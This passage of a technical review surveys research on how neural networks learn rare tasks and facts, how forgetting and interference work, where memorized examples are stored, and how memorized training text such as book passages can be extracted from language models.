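The utility rule describes the best solution for a given width, but training also has to reach that solution. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single neuron and two tasks, each of which has one feature. The neuron's direction makes an angle θ with the common task's feature, so at θ = 0 it serves only the common task. A batch of rare examples increases θ slightly, and each common batch reduces it again. After G common batches,

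$$\theta_G\approx\theta_0\,e^{-2\eta G},$$

where θ₀ is the small angle just after the rare batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With η = 0.001, 88% of the change survives 64 common batches, but only 8% survives 1,280. If the network has a second neuron, one neuron settles on each task and the erasing stops.

This is interference in the training updates, as opposed to interference between active features. In wider networks, common tasks change the shared layer only to the extent that they still have unexplained error. Huang and colleagues prove that

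$$\|G_F\|\le 2\sqrt{\lambda_1\,\delta_F},$$

where the left side is the size of the common tasks' combined gradient, δ_F is their remaining error weighted by frequency, and λ₁ is the largest utility among their features. Reducing the remaining error to a hundredth reduces this upper limit to a tenth. A wider network can fit more of the common tasks' features, so it can reach a lower limit.

The bound alone doesn't explain forgetting, because the common gradient is zero at the exact optimum for the common tasks, whatever the width. A rare batch moves the network away from that optimum, and common batches then push it back. The network eventually forgets the rare feature if its utility is lower than that of the weakest stored common feature, which is the same threshold as in the utility rule.

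Huang and colleagues varied the time between rare examples while keeping their overall frequency fixed. They withheld a rare task for a number of steps, then supplied all its missed examples in one batch. For a task that makes up 0.06% of the data, a batch of 512 would contain about 20 rare examples every 64 steps, or about 390 every 1,280 steps. With longer gaps, networks had learned less of the rare task by the end of training, and the drop was much steeper in narrow networks. The common tasks were largely unaffected.

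The utility rule predicts the same outcome for every gap between rare batches, so the result shows that learning also depends on timing. Packing the examples together also changes the updates, because the training method capped the size of each update, so the measurements between batches are better evidence of forgetting than the final scores. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each rare batch and then forgot nearly all of it, while wide networks retained enough for later batches to add to.

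### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two artificial tasks that such text is unlikely to contain. Both tasks use 100 random tokens, each with a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a word that stands for "true" if the first token has the lower value and "false" otherwise. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stands for "true". In the addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, wrapping around at 100.

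The frequency of the added examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. At the lowest frequency, one added example appeared in every ten batches of about four million tokens each.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. When comparison examples were fairly frequent, at 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ or more, models of all sizes improved at the task at about the same rate relative to their general language ability. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, while the larger ones continued. Spacing the examples further apart at the same overall frequency made the models worse at the task, though small gaps made almost no difference.

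Storage limits can't explain why the small models failed. Storing the order of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits. Even memorizing the labels of all 5,000 training pairs in the comparison task would take only about 5,000 bits, and the smallest model has millions of parameters.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the features the models used. In a model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer represented the order of the tokens. When they replaced a token's value along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as expected 96% of the time, so the model was using this feature. For addition, the features were wave patterns that repeat across the values from 0 to 99, which suit arithmetic that wraps around. Both kinds of feature were more developed in larger models and in models that saw the task more often.

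The evidence about interference comes from the gradients of a few neurons important to the comparison task. The researchers compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would most improve the task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 (± 0.02) in the one-billion-parameter model. A positive average should help the task, so the evidence for interference is that the similarity varied more from batch to batch in the small model. The difference in width alone should produce some of this difference in variation, because random vectors overlap less in more dimensions.

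Huang and colleagues did not vary task complexity in language models or test larger models, heavily overtrained models or extreme frequencies. Their language-model runs also had a fixed length, so the results can't show that a small model would never learn a task. The researchers see their account as complementary to explanations based on what a network can represent or how efficiently it uses data.

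### Learning a task without memorizing its examples

Huang and colleagues trained models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the other half, so memorizing the training answers would not help on the test. Guessing would be right about half the time for comparison and 1% of the time for addition. Larger models did well on new comparison pairs even when the task was rare in training. On addition, grokking, or delayed generalization, occurred only in larger models trained frequently on the task.

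Huang and colleagues suggest that memorization can help a model learn a rare task, because traces of individual examples can accumulate until the model finds the general rule. The grokking result fits this idea, but they didn't measure whether the models had stored particular examples. In the regression experiments, every input was new, and the wide networks retained a feature useful for the whole task. Retaining a rare task is therefore different from label memorization in Feldman's sense.

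### The quantization model

An earlier paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), also proposed that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. It treats knowledge and skills as discrete pieces, called quanta, and assumes that the frequency of the k-th most common quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). After a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove is proportional to 1/n^α. If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, loss falls smoothly as networks grow, even though each skill appears suddenly.

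Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial subtasks, each of which required deciding whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had an approximate network size below which networks did not learn it, but the average loss across subtasks fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models was weaker. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 predictions by the similarity of their gradients, as a rough way to find quanta. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. They thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete.

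The utility rule doesn't require this assumption at the level of tasks. In the example above, a network of width 20 has learned 61% of the rare task, and the next 20 dimensions all go to minor features of the common task. Such partial learning could explain why performance improves gradually with size.

### When facts are too rare to learn

Facts compete with other training material in much the same way. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Storing all the biographies would have taken only about a tenth of the model's capacity, at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

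Gu and colleagues compare a model trained on web text and biographies to someone packing a knapsack, because it should use its next bit of capacity where doing so reduces the average loss most. As long as web text offers the larger reduction, the model learns no biographies. Once its size or the share of biographies in its training data passes a threshold, the model rapidly learns many of them.

This explanation predicts that a model can learn more facts from a smaller collection. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with a model of 410 million parameters, which learned almost nothing from a full collection of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only half the biographies but showed each one twice as often, its accuracy on the full collection rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was almost zero.

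In another experiment, the minimum frequency at which the model learned a fact fell by slightly more than half each time the model doubled in size. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for learning to calculate the slope of a line between two points. There were 99 million possible questions, so the model had to learn the method, not just memorize answers, to perform well. Near the threshold, training time rose at least exponentially as the share of biographies in the training data fell, which makes very slow learning hard to distinguish from no learning.

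Early evidence from real facts seemed to show that models didn't store rare ones. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had had many relevant documents, but little on those that had had few, because the original model already did poorly on them.

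Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match a strong question-answering system on rare facts, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Later results suggest that just storing such facts takes far fewer parameters. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the article's preceding text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without step-by-step reasoning. For such models, encoding rates for popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points.

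The scoring exaggerates the difference between encoding and recall. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. If a model independently got each prompt right 90% of the time, it would appear to encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. Because the encoding rate was high, a wrong answer is still weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

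An entity's popularity still affects what models can produce about it. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for obscure entities and 39% for popular ones. This measure doesn't distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it has stored but can't retrieve.

### Forgetting and spare capacity

Experiments on forgetting also test whether new and old material compete for capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on text that included English and then trained them further on Spanish. During the Spanish training, they penalized changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated earlier. A model first trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity and could improve at Spanish only by getting worse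 at English.

Larger models forgot less, but giving a model more examples of old tasks, a technique called replay, had a bigger effect than size. In one experiment, a model with two million parameters learned four simple tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but it forgot none of them when it was trained on examples it had generated itself. Replay in effect shortens the gap between examples of an old task. Marek and colleagues also found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting but required more training steps. This fits the one-neuron formula, in which the loss depends on the learning rate multiplied by the gap.

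Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish between losing a feature and losing the ability to read it. A feature's capacity, as Scherlis and colleagues defined it, falls if its direction moves closer to other features' directions, or if its vector shrinks while overlapping with theirs. Later layers can't undo this loss. If the feature keeps its capacity but its direction changes, a new readout can recover it.

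Masip and colleagues tested this on a small image model that learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Rebuilding the readout restored accuracy on the first pair of classes but helped only slightly with the others, which suggests that most of the forgetting came from fading features. They consider these results preliminary. In the regression experiments of Huang and colleagues, the rare task disappeared from the shared layer, so a new readout couldn't have recovered it. Their tests of different gaps in OLMo measured only the loss on the task, so they don't show whether the small models had lost the features or only the ability to read them.

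## Are memorized examples stored in neurons of their own?

Most memorized examples probably don't have neurons of their own. Researchers can often stop a network from reproducing an example by disabling a few neurons, weights or attention heads, but the network usually uses those parts for other inputs too. Memorized examples are stored more separately when they are unusual, such as random strings, or when the training method enforces separation.

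### Three positions and how to test them

A language model that can recite a poem might have a few dedicated neurons that respond to the poem and do little else. Storage could instead be spread out, as small changes to many weights that the model also uses for other text. Or the model might process the poem as it does other text, while a few shared neurons make small local corrections that steer the output toward the memorized wording. Spread-out storage and local corrections are compatible, since many neurons can each make a small correction. The data-point features in toy models count as spread-out storage because each example's direction runs across several neurons.

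The usual experiment is ablation. Researchers pick out the neurons that seem to matter for an example, set their activations to zero or to an average value, and check whether the network still produces the example. If it doesn't, the network needed those neurons, but they may also serve thousands of other inputs. They may also be only part of the route from the prompt to the stored example. Telling the positions apart takes further tests:

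| Test | Dedicated neurons | Spread-out storage | Local corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the neurons found for one example | Only that example disappears | Recall weakens gradually, or other abilities suffer too | The example disappears, and other inputs that use the neurons suffer |
| Record the same neurons on other inputs | Almost no activity | Activity on many inputs | A regular pattern with exceptions at memorized examples |
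| Try other prompts after disabling them | None brings the example back | Some bring it back | Some may, if other neurons make corrections too |

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ablation can stop recall without settling where the memorized text is stored. The study used 64 passages memorized by Pythia, a family of open language models. In the version with one billion parameters, setting well under a thousandth of the internal parameters to zero ended exact recall of almost all the passages and raised the loss on passages the model had not memorized by less than 0.1. In models of up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough to end recall.

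A head that the model needs for dozens of unrelated passages can't be dedicated to any one of them. Eichin and colleagues describe it as part of a shared mechanism for memorization, and they leave open how the ablations affect other predictions. Their test also makes passages look easy to erase, because a passage counts as memorized only if the model produces the next 32 tokens without a mistake. If the model independently had a 95% chance of getting each token right after the ablation, it would reproduce only about 19% of the 32-token endings.

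In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Chang, Thomason and Jia compared methods for locating the neurons responsible for a memorized sequence. The methods found neurons that mattered for the sequence, but these neurons were not necessarily specific to it.

### Evidence for dedicated neurons

The best-known evidence for dedicated neurons comes from image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues looked for the smallest number of neurons whose removal changed the prediction for a training image. This number was far smaller for memorized images than for typical ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

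This result fits dedicated neurons, but a simpler explanation is that predictions for memorized images are easier to disrupt. Thousands of similar photographs support the prediction for a typical mallard, so removing a few neurons leaves plenty of evidence for the right label. A memorized image has less support, so a small disturbance anywhere in the network might change its prediction.

*Uncovering memorization effect in the presence of spurious correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small set of neurons memorizes minority groups, which are training examples that break a misleading pattern, such as a water bird photographed on land when most water birds in the data appear on water. Networks often classify such examples correctly in training but not in testing. Changing how the network memorized them during training significantly affected its accuracy on these groups.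 The examples in a group share these neurons, so the finding doesn't imply that each photograph has its own neuron.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found that some sparse neurons in the early layers of language models act as access points to single entities, such as a particular person. The study located them with prompts about different attributes of the same entity and tested them on aliases, acronyms and misspellings. Not every entity had such neurons, and they may not be the only way models access entities. The facts about an entity also need not be stored in these neurons. A neuron could identify a person while later layers supply the birthplace and profession.

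### Erased images that come back

Image generators provide the clearest case of an ablation that seemed to delete memorized examples but didn't. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open diffusion model, reproduces some training images almost exactly when given their original captions.

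*Finding NeMo* (2024) claimed to pinpoint individual neurons responsible for memorizing images and proposed removing them as a permanent fix. The same year, *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) found that the neurons identified from different sets of memorized images overlapped heavily, which suggested that the images rely on a shared mechanism.

Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, checked whether NeMo and a second removal method, Wanda, had really erased the images. After removing the weights each method identified, they adjusted the embedding directly, in 50 small steps, to make the model produce the missing image.

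| Model | Memorized images reproduced from the caption | Reproduced after adjusting the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | – |
| After removal with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After removal with Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The "erased" images must still have been in the weights, because the same 50 steps reproduced at most 2% of images the model had not memorized. A flexible enough embedding could in principle make a model generate any image, but doing so for an arbitrary image took more than 500 steps.

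For one memorized image, Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted 100 random embeddings, and all 100 led to the image. Different embeddings for the same image produced very different activations, so the removal methods selected different weights. With Wanda, the selected weights overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. The overlap was about as large for two embeddings of the same image as for the captions of two different images.

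Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization in these models is not local. They show that the removal methods blocked one route to the image and left others open. Their evidence against a compact store elsewhere is weaker, because each method examined only one type of layer. Still, Wanda eliminated the images only when it removed 10% of the weights instead of 1%, and removing that many badly damaged the model's other pictures. Retraining all the weights against many adjusted embeddings reduced the share of recoverable images to 2% without lowering image quality.

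Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a new case for localization in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*. They compared each attention head's behavior with and without the prompt. For memorized images, a few heads in the early layers changed much more than the rest. Weakening the three most affected heads in a layer sharply reduced copying, while weakening the three least affected barely reduced it.

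Lian and colleagues' full method removed the prompt-specific part of the output of three heads in each of the first four attention layers that read the prompt. This reduced the generated images' average similarity to the training image from 0.51 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. Doing the same in the twelve later layers reduced it only to 0.22 and made the generated images match their prompts much less closely.

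These heads carry the prompt's influence into the image, and Lian and colleagues choose them separately for each prompt. Weakening the heads should block the caption's influence on the image whether or not they store anything. Lian and colleagues' main tests use the original captions, so they don't resolve the objection from Kowalczuk and colleagues, who recovered images without the captions.

### Rare-token neurons

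Some neurons in language models have an unusually large effect on rare tokens. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) replaced the activation of each neuron in the last feed-forward layer with its average and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, about 1.7% of the layer's neurons had more influence than the trend among the other influential neurons predicted. This group emerged gradually during training, and its neurons tended to be active together but not with others. The researchers likened them to a separate memory system for exceptions, such as the hippocampus in the brain.

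Later that year, the same three researchers changed their account in *Distributed Specialization* (2025). They still found a small group of highly influential neurons for rare tokens, about 1% of the layer, and no such group for common tokens. But they now described these neurons as spread through the layer and coordinated with one another, with no separate module or dedicated attention heads. The paper explicitly contrasts this arrangement with a separate memory system.

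*Distributed Specialization* also finds evidence of coordination in the neurons' weights. It calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of a group's weights, which measure how much the weights vary along each of several independent directions. If the eigenvalues are heavy-tailed, a few directions account for far more of the variation than the rest. The share of eigenvalues above a size x falls roughly as 1/x^α, where α is the Hill exponent, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Doubling x cuts that share to about a quarter when α is 2 and to about 1/256 when α is 8. According to a conference abstract of the paper, α was between 1.57 and 4.30 for rare-token neurons and between 6.37 and 9.33 for other neurons.

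The weights of rare-token neurons therefore have much more structure in common than those of random neurons. Under the theory behind the measure, this is a sign of specialization. But neurons that strongly affect the output may have unusual weights whatever they specialize in, so a fairer comparison would use neurons that influence common tokens as strongly as these influence rare ones.

The evidence that the neurons don't form a cluster is less consistent. Modularity measures how strongly a set of neurons splits into tightly connected groups. In the abstract, rare-token neurons score 0.05 to 0.11 and controls score 0.04 to 0.09, which is almost no difference. In the full paper, the scores are 0.27 to 0.39 and 0.15 to 0.19, and rare-token neurons score 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as controls in all five models. The paper still concludes that they don't cluster, because the difference was statistically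 significant in only one model, but higher scores in all five are weak support for that conclusion.

Neither account is directly about memorized examples, since a rare token can occur in many documents. The later paper excluded the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. A smooth curve for common tokens doesn't show that the rare-token neurons are inactive on those tokens.

### Memorized passages in language models

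Studies of whole passages give better evidence for distributed storage. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Yang and Potts found that certain tokens in the prompt act as triggers. At these tokens, the model's early layers encode a few influential tokens of the memorized ending, and the model uses its general language ability to produce the rest. A paragraph stored this way has no single location because it depends on many triggers and on components that the model uses for all text.

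Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that studies of where memorized text is stored have mixed two kinds of passage: those whose endings the model can guess because the prompt determines much of the ending, as in a list that repeats a template, and those whose endings it has to recall. They trained image classifiers on maps of Pythia's attention, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to sort passages into "guess", "recall" and "not memorized". On the hardest category, the classifiers had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 89%. The equivalent score was 65% with an older four-category scheme based partly on how many copies of a passage the training data contained. Correcting for chance gives 84% and 53%.

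The classifiers used early layers to recognize guessed passages and attention between neighboring tokens in later layers to recognize recalled ones. This could explain why earlier studies located memorization in different places. But part of the separation follows from the definition, because guessed passages are often repetitive, and repetitive text produces diagonal stripes in attention maps whether or not the model has memorized it.

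Eichin and colleagues excluded repetitive passages and code, and still found that early layers mattered most for memorization. They measured sensitivity to changes in the weights, while Dentan and colleagues measured patterns of attention, so both findings can be right. Memorization could depend on the weights of early layers and still be most distinctive in the attention patterns of later layers.

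Eichin and colleagues also examined how memorized passages persist through training. They simulated the update that each passage would cause at different points in training and compared it with updates from other text. Updates from other text tended to undo the memorization of passages with more than five copies in the training data, especially in the early layers, but had almost no effect on average for passages with five copies or fewer. The passages with more copies therefore need repetition to restore what other updates erase, much as narrow networks needed frequent examples of rare tasks.

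But passages with few exact copies may not be as rare as they look. Dentan and colleagues report that such passages have no distinctive attention pattern. Huang, Yang and Potts found that most of them had near-copies in the training data or followed a template. If the passages that Eichin and colleagues chose also had near-copies, those might have helped the model retain them.

### Small corrections to a general computation

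Du, Mondorf and colleagues (*Reason to Rote*, 2025) provide the most detailed evidence for local corrections. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers, and tested it on new sums.

The model first learned to add. By step 4,000, it gave the right answers to nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still solved new sums almost perfectly.

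The model still did the addition for mislabeled sums and then changed the result. Du and colleagues applied the model's final readout to its earlier layers to see what answer it would give if it stopped there. One layer before the end, the readout gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. After the last layer, it gave the memorized digit almost every time.

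For example, one model had memorized the wrong answer 6,108 for 3,536 + 4,028 (the correct sum is 7,564). Before memorization, one of its neurons was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, so it helped with addition in general. Afterward, the neuron kept roughly the same pattern, but its activation on this one problem had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Deleting the neuron would also remove its contribution to thousands of other sums.

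Du and colleagues tested whether such shifts cause the memorized answers by restoring the neurons' earlier activations without changing any weights. Recall of the wrong answers fell sharply, while performance on new sums hardly changed. This test provides better evidence than an ordinary ablation because the neurons still contribute to general computation.

In a second task, a model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed information about the mentor from the activations, the model also became worse at recalling wrong answers it had memorized, even though it could have memorized them without working out who the mentor was. Disabling important attention heads harmed the reasoning more than the memorization, which suggests that the memorized answers drew on several sources at once and that local corrections can also be spread across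 the network.

These models were small, and each wrong answer contradicted a rule the model had already learned. No such rule produces a memorized phone number, so the model can't compute a rule-based answer first and has less to build a correction on.

### Separating memorization by curvature

Memorization and general ability may share neurons but still use different directions in the weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for such directions using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from a minimum. For a small step of size ε in direction v,

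$$L(\theta+\varepsilon v)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,v^{\top}Hv,$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and H for its matrix of second derivatives. The curvature in direction v is vᵀHv. If it is 100, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, and if it is 1, the same step raises the loss by 0.005.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, among others, had found high curvature around individual memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues point out that the directions used for memorization have low curvature when averaged over all examples. Suppose that each of 1,000 memorized examples depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the rest. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.1, while a direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, averages 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore a good place to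 look for memorization.

The full matrix H is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximate it for one weight matrix W at a time. They collect the activations entering W and the gradients at its output from about 20 million tokens of text. From these, they find input directions vⱼ, along which the activations vary by an amount μⱼ, and output directions uᵢ, along which the gradients vary by λᵢ. The weight matrix then splits into components:

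$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j.$$

The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total curvature and sets the other coefficients Cᵢⱼ to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two weight matrices in each of three late layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. A component usually involves many neurons, so the edit doesn't remove particular neurons.

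Before the edit, the model recited 99.9% of a test set of memorized training passages exactly. Afterward, it recited 3.4%. On famous quotations, recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which learns from examples of memorized text which weights to remove, reduced the two figures to 6.0% and 60.0%. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The effect on other tasks varied widely:

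| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions that need stored facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy seemed to fall most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on questions about who runs a company but hardly changed on questions about a country's largest city. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original reasoning but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may depend on memorized sums or on precise calculations that few other inputs need, but Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know which.

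The results show that recitation and reasoning depend on partly different directions in the weights. Because the edit suppresses thousands of directions at once, the results don't show whether each passage has its own. Curvature also wasn't essential in the 7B model, where a simpler method that drops the smallest components of the weight matrices, without using any data, reduced recitation to 3.0% and 17.5%. Curvature had a clearer advantage on quotations in a smaller language model and in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. The curvature-based edit reduced the share of wrong labels the classifier reproduced from 82% to 3.5% and raised its test accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%.

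Merullo and colleagues used labeled examples of memorized text to choose which layers to edit, although the curvature method can find the components without them. They don't claim that the edit deletes memories. When they varied where the prompt began, the edited model reproduced an average of 13 tokens of a passage exactly, up from about 7.

### Designing networks that keep memorization separate

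How cleanly memorized text can be removed from a model depends partly on the kind of text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained small models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second version, the repeated stories also contained strings of random tokens. They then tried two methods of finding and disabling the neurons responsible for the repeated material. One removed the random strings with little damage to the model, but neither could cleanly remove the ordinary stories. Studies that plant random strings may therefore overstate how separate memorized natural text is from the rest of the model.

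One possible remedy, gradient masking, assigns neurons to memorization in advance. Repeated passages update only the "memorization" neurons, and all other text updates only the "general" neurons. Ghosal and colleagues found that this made the model worse even with all its neurons in place, because no neuron learned from both kinds of text. Removing the memorization neurons did further damage, because the general neurons had come to depend on their output during training.

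Memorization sinks avoid both problems. Most neurons are shared and learn from all the text. Each passage also gets its own fixed set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that passage. After training, developers switch off all the neurons that aren't shared. Maini and colleagues had used a similar scheme in image classifiers, where switching off the assigned neurons reduced accuracy on memorized examples from 100% to 3%.

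The shared neurons in this design can memorize a passage, but the design relies on interference, in which training updates from other text partly erase what they have stored before the passage appears again. The passage's own neurons are inactive during those updates, so they keep what they have learned. As these neurons get better at predicting the passage, less error remains for the shared neurons to correct.

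Ghosal and colleagues tested this on language models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the loss on repeated passages was about 200 times lower than on similar passages the model hadn't seen. With the sinks switched off, the models still predicted new text as well as ordinarily trained ones. This closed more than half of the gap but not all of it, so some memorization remained in the shared neurons. The method also requires developers to recognize repeated passages during training, though it tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels.

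Mixture-of-experts models also divide up their parameters, but not with the aim of isolating memorized examples. They send each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Earlier studies cited by Ghosal and colleagues found that experts specialize mainly in low-level syntax and often duplicate one another, so routing alone doesn't give a memorized passage its own neurons.

Engram (2026), a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, adds a large lookup table to a language model. The last few tokens determine which entries the model retrieves, and the context determines how strongly those entries affect its activations. The phrase "boat-billed heron" would have entries that a researcher could find and inspect. But the model retrieves the same entries in every document that contains the phrase, and many entries over a long passage. The rest of the network can also still memorize.

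## Which memorized training data can be extracted?

To extract a memorized passage, someone who can only send prompts has to get the model to write it out. Language models can write out a few famous books almost in full, but they rarely reproduce a passage that appeared only once in their training data. This seems to conflict with Feldman's theory that accurate networks have to memorize examples that appear only once.

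### Testing for extraction

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the tokens that precede it in the training data. The usual test is to give the model 50 tokens and check whether it produces the next 50.

In this test, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so the answer is yes or no. In ordinary use, models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate the probability of the exact ending:

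$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\Pr(\text{token }t\mid\text{prompt and earlier tokens}).$$

They count an ending as extracted if p is at least 0.001. An ending at this threshold appears once in 1,000 tries on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 63% in 1,000 tries and 95% in about 3,000.

A 50-token ending reaches the threshold only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. A model that always outputs the most likely token produces the whole ending on the first try if every token has that probability, but never produces it if 49 tokens are certain and one has a probability of 0.001. Exact tests also miss copies with small differences, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tries to count.

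A model can also produce text that it hasn't memorized. One published test counts a sentence as memorized if a prompt shorter than the sentence makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed that, by this test, Llama 2 13B has memorized both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

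To correct for this, they run the same test on comparable text from outside the training data. If they test 999 unseen passages, for example, and accept a false-positive rate of 1%, a training passage counts as memorized only if it is more probable than the tenth most probable unseen passage.

For 50-token endings from books, such comparisons put Llama 3.1 70B's memorization thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An ending with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ counts as memorized, but at a million tries per second the model would take about three million years to produce it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if the model has memorized it and is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries.

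### Model size, copies and context

In early measurements of what makes text extractable, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from the Pile, the models' 825-gigabyte training set. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages with more copies in the training data were also more likely to be extractable, although the models reproduced a few that had only a handful of copies.

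Longer prompts also increased extraction. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Some memorized text can therefore be extracted only by someone who already has a long piece of the original.

These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues chose many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. To check whether the passages were simply predictable, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

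Newer work also suggests that repetition matters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models with three billion parameters memorized passages only after more than trivial repetition. Additional copies had a diminishing effect on a model trained to predict text from left to right. In a model trained to fill in gaps, extraction rose more steadily with repetition but stayed low with few copies. Partial repetition seems to matter too. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared sequences that were about equally hard for a model at first and that it began to learn at about the same rate. Those it later memorized usually shared much more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data.

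### Extracting books

A model can memorize one work almost completely even if it has memorized little of its training set on average. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. For individual books, they tested passages starting about every ten characters and measured coverage, the share of the text that fell within the extractable ending of at least one passage.

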